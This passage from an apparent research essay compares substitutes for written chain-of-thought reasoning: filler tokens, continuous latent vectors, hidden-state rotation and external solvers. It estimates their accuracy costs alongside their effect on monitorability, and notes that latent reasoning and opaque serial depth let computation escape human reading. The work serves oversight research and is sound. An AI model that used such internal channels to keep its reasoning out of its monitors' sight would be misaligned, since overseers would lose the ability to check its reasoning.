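Their model could use the dots only after training on chains that split the problem into independent sums. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier results wasn't enough. Some large models now benefit from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 systems of equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for 3da − 79. Filler between the question and the answer raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. But when the task was to recall two facts and add them, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

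To see what the models were computing, Brauer and colleagues also converted the hidden states at the filler positions into the words or numbers they most resembled, and found the intermediate values there. On the equations, these values appeared in the same order of layers as without filler, but across more positions. This suggests that the network already had enough depth for the problem and used the extra positions to solve it more reliably. When the researchers copied the filler's stored states from one problem into another, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the model was using what it had stored there.

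The same experiments tested Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, with an empty thinking block. It scored 31% on the equations without filler and 46% with it. This setup prevented almost all written steps, whereas Ma and colleagues' method of skipping the thinking only limited them, because their model could still write out a solution.

### Continuous latent reasoning

A model can also reason in a sequence of vectors instead of words. In Coconut, a method by Shibo Hao and colleagues, the final hidden state from one pass becomes the input to the next, so the model doesn't have to choose a word in between. Unlike filler, this carries results from the top layer back to the bottom, which adds serial computation. Training is difficult because nobody can write out the correct vectors for the model to imitate. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut's training checks only the final answer. *SIM-CoT* makes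 training more stable by adding a training signal for each step in the sequence.

Ye and colleagues tested a related method, SoftCoT, in which a small assistant model produces the vectors. With Qwen 2.5 7B, SoftCoT scored 65.2% on MATH-500, compared with 72.4% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, it scored 0% with all four models tested. Ordinary prompting never scored above 10% on either exam, so the gap was at most three problems out of 30.

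We also can't tell from these scores how much written reasoning the vectors replaced, because the models still wrote their answers as ordinary text. LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 81% on GSM8K when Ye and colleagues added only meaningless placeholders to the prompt, but 9% when Mehrafarin and Konstas made it answer directly. So it must have written out steps in Ye and colleagues' tests, and it probably did with SoftCoT too.

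### Rotating one hidden state

The largest improvement in direct answers comes from the main experiment by Mehrafarin and Konstas. They had the model answer each question with a chain of thought and saved its hidden state at every token. They then inserted each state into the direct prompt, one at a time, and checked whether the model answered correctly. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, about 17% of the states produced a correct answer. For each question, they averaged the successful states and subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones. Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction.

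Across the 25 tasks, this single change raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with a chain-of-thought accuracy of 69%. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 52% to 86%, compared with a chain-of-thought accuracy of 77%.

However, the method requires knowing the correct answer, because the researchers used it to decide which states worked. On a multiple-choice question, a state that makes the model answer B may encode little more than the letter B. The method also needs the chain of thought it is supposed to replace. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions for a whole task, LLaMA's accuracy stayed at 46% and Qwen's fell to 50%, even on the questions used to build the average. They also trained a program to predict the direction from the direct prompt, but that didn't help either.

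On arithmetic after the rotation, LLaMA wrote mostly short calculations rather than answering directly, averaging 39 tokens on GSM8K and 55 on nested expressions. The experiment shows that a small intervention at the start can lead a model to a correct answer, often with far less text. However, it doesn't provide a permitted substitute for written reasoning, so it doesn't reduce what would be lost by denying deliberation.

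### Which substitutes defeat the purpose

Whether a model reasons internally or in writing matters to someone who wants to discourage internal search, but not to someone who only wants faster answers.

| Substitute | Where the intermediate work takes place | Adds serial computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Internalized chain | In the layers of a single pass | No |
| Pause or filler tokens | In the hidden states above those tokens | No |
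| Continuous latent reasoning | In vectors passed from one step to the next | Yes |
| Empty thinking block | In the visible solution, if the model may write one | Yes |
| Justification after the answer | Nowhere that can affect the answer | No |
| External solver | In a separate program | Yes, outside the network |

The first three replacements move deliberation inside the network. Latent reasoning most defeats the purpose, because it gives the network a working memory that people can't easily read. Internalized multiplication is less worrying, since the model follows a fixed procedure and has nothing to search for. Filler falls between the two. Brauer and colleagues recovered 82–94% of the intermediate values from the hidden states, but only on tasks with a few clearly defined intermediate steps.

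Asking for a justification after the answer keeps the work out of the network but recovers very little accuracy. In the experiment by Sin and colleagues, it raised GSM8K scores by an average of 0.1 points across ten models. External solvers are much more promising, and they fit Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that developers supply the search themselves. But a person or a model still has to put the problem into a form the solver accepts.

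### The cost by kind of task

The table applies the definition to results from earlier experiments. It uses the highest score with reasoning and the score of the best acceptable substitute for which a comparable score is available. This excludes methods that need the answer key.

| Task | Restriction | Best substitute with a score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2026, V4-Pro | No thinking trace | A solution in the visible answer | 63.5 points |
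| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | No written steps | Internalized chain | 17 points |
| Planning problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No reasoning by the model | Classical planner | 3 points |
| SimpleQA Verified, V4-Pro | No thinking trace | An answer without a trace | 12.9 points |
| Product reviews with five labels, seven models | No thinking trace | An answer without a trace | −3.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, V4-Pro | No thinking trace | Commands and test results | 7.0 points |

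Denying deliberation would lower performance most in mathematics. The HMMT figure probably understates the loss from a full ban on written steps, which would also rule out a solution in the visible answer. On GSM8K, Mistral's loss rises from 17 to 30 points if the restriction also rules out internalized chains.

How much denying deliberation would hurt planning depends almost entirely on whether the system can use a planner. With a planner, it would lose about 3 points on Corrêa and colleagues' ordinary problems and gain slightly on the disguised ones. Without one, the loss could be very large, judging by how few of the same problems GPT-4.1 solved. The 3-point loss is a best case, because the planner received every problem in a formal language, and most real planning problems don't come in that form.

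On factual questions, a search tool would probably recover more than the 12.9 points that V4-Pro loses without step-by-step reasoning. On judgement tasks, models often score about the same or better without it, though reasoning did help the seven models in the table choose among 27 emotions.

In software tasks, denying an agent deliberation reduces its performance slightly, but this holds only while the agent can run commands. SWE-bench scores don't show how well it would do if all intermediate steps were banned.

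### What written reasoning reveals about internal search

Judging the proposals from Hubinger and colleagues by these losses assumes that written reasoning and internal search serve the same function. If they do, the tasks on which a model needs to write out steps are also those on which a network's performance would drop most if it couldn't search internally.

One argument for this assumption is that a transformer can do only a limited amount of serial computation before it has to write something down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a network's opaque serial depth as the longest series of simple operations it can perform between two points that people can interpret, such as two written tokens. Operations that can run at the same time count as one, so adding 1,024 numbers in pairs counts as ten operations.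 They calculate upper limits of about 4,500 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,700 for the largest.

Thousands of operations may leave less room for planning than they seem to, because a single step of reasoning can use up many of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite a proof that shallow circuits can't solve a general form of planning, assuming a widely believed conjecture. Like the permutation results, the proof applies to the hardest cases and doesn't rule out short searches.

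Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a related measure and find that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't change it, which helps explain the results on internalized chains. Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 to use its existing depth better but couldn't add to it.

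The experiments support the assumption best on long problems. V4-Pro solved almost no Apex problems in Non-think mode, so any search it could do internally did not replace a long trace. The experiments support the assumption only weakly on shorter problems, because a low direct score may only reflect a lack of suitable training, as GPT-2's did on multiplication.

Much of the benefit of written reasoning also comes from carrying out steps rather than searching for an approach. Sprague and colleagues found that most of the gain on GSM8K came from carrying out a plan the model had already written. A network that could calculate but not search might therefore keep much of its accuracy on word problems. The losses in the table would then overstate how much discouraging search would hurt performance on school mathematics, though probably not on olympiad problems or planning puzzles, where finding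 an approach is the main difficulty.

These experiments could also underestimate the cost of denying deliberation, because direct scores already include any benefit from search inside the network, and none of the experiments removed that search. If models rely on short internal searches to choose a word, a move or the next step of a chain of thought, limiting those searches could lower accuracy even on tasks where written reasoning adds nothing.

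A developer could, however, limit internal computation and still let the model write without a length limit. The model would then do the long serial work that mathematics requires in text that people can read, and its performance might suffer much less than under a ban on written steps. It could still search for plans in its chain of thought, but that search would be easier to monitor. To measure the effect on performance, a developer could train two otherwise identical networks, one with a penalty on internal computation, and compare them on the same tasks with written reasoning allowed.
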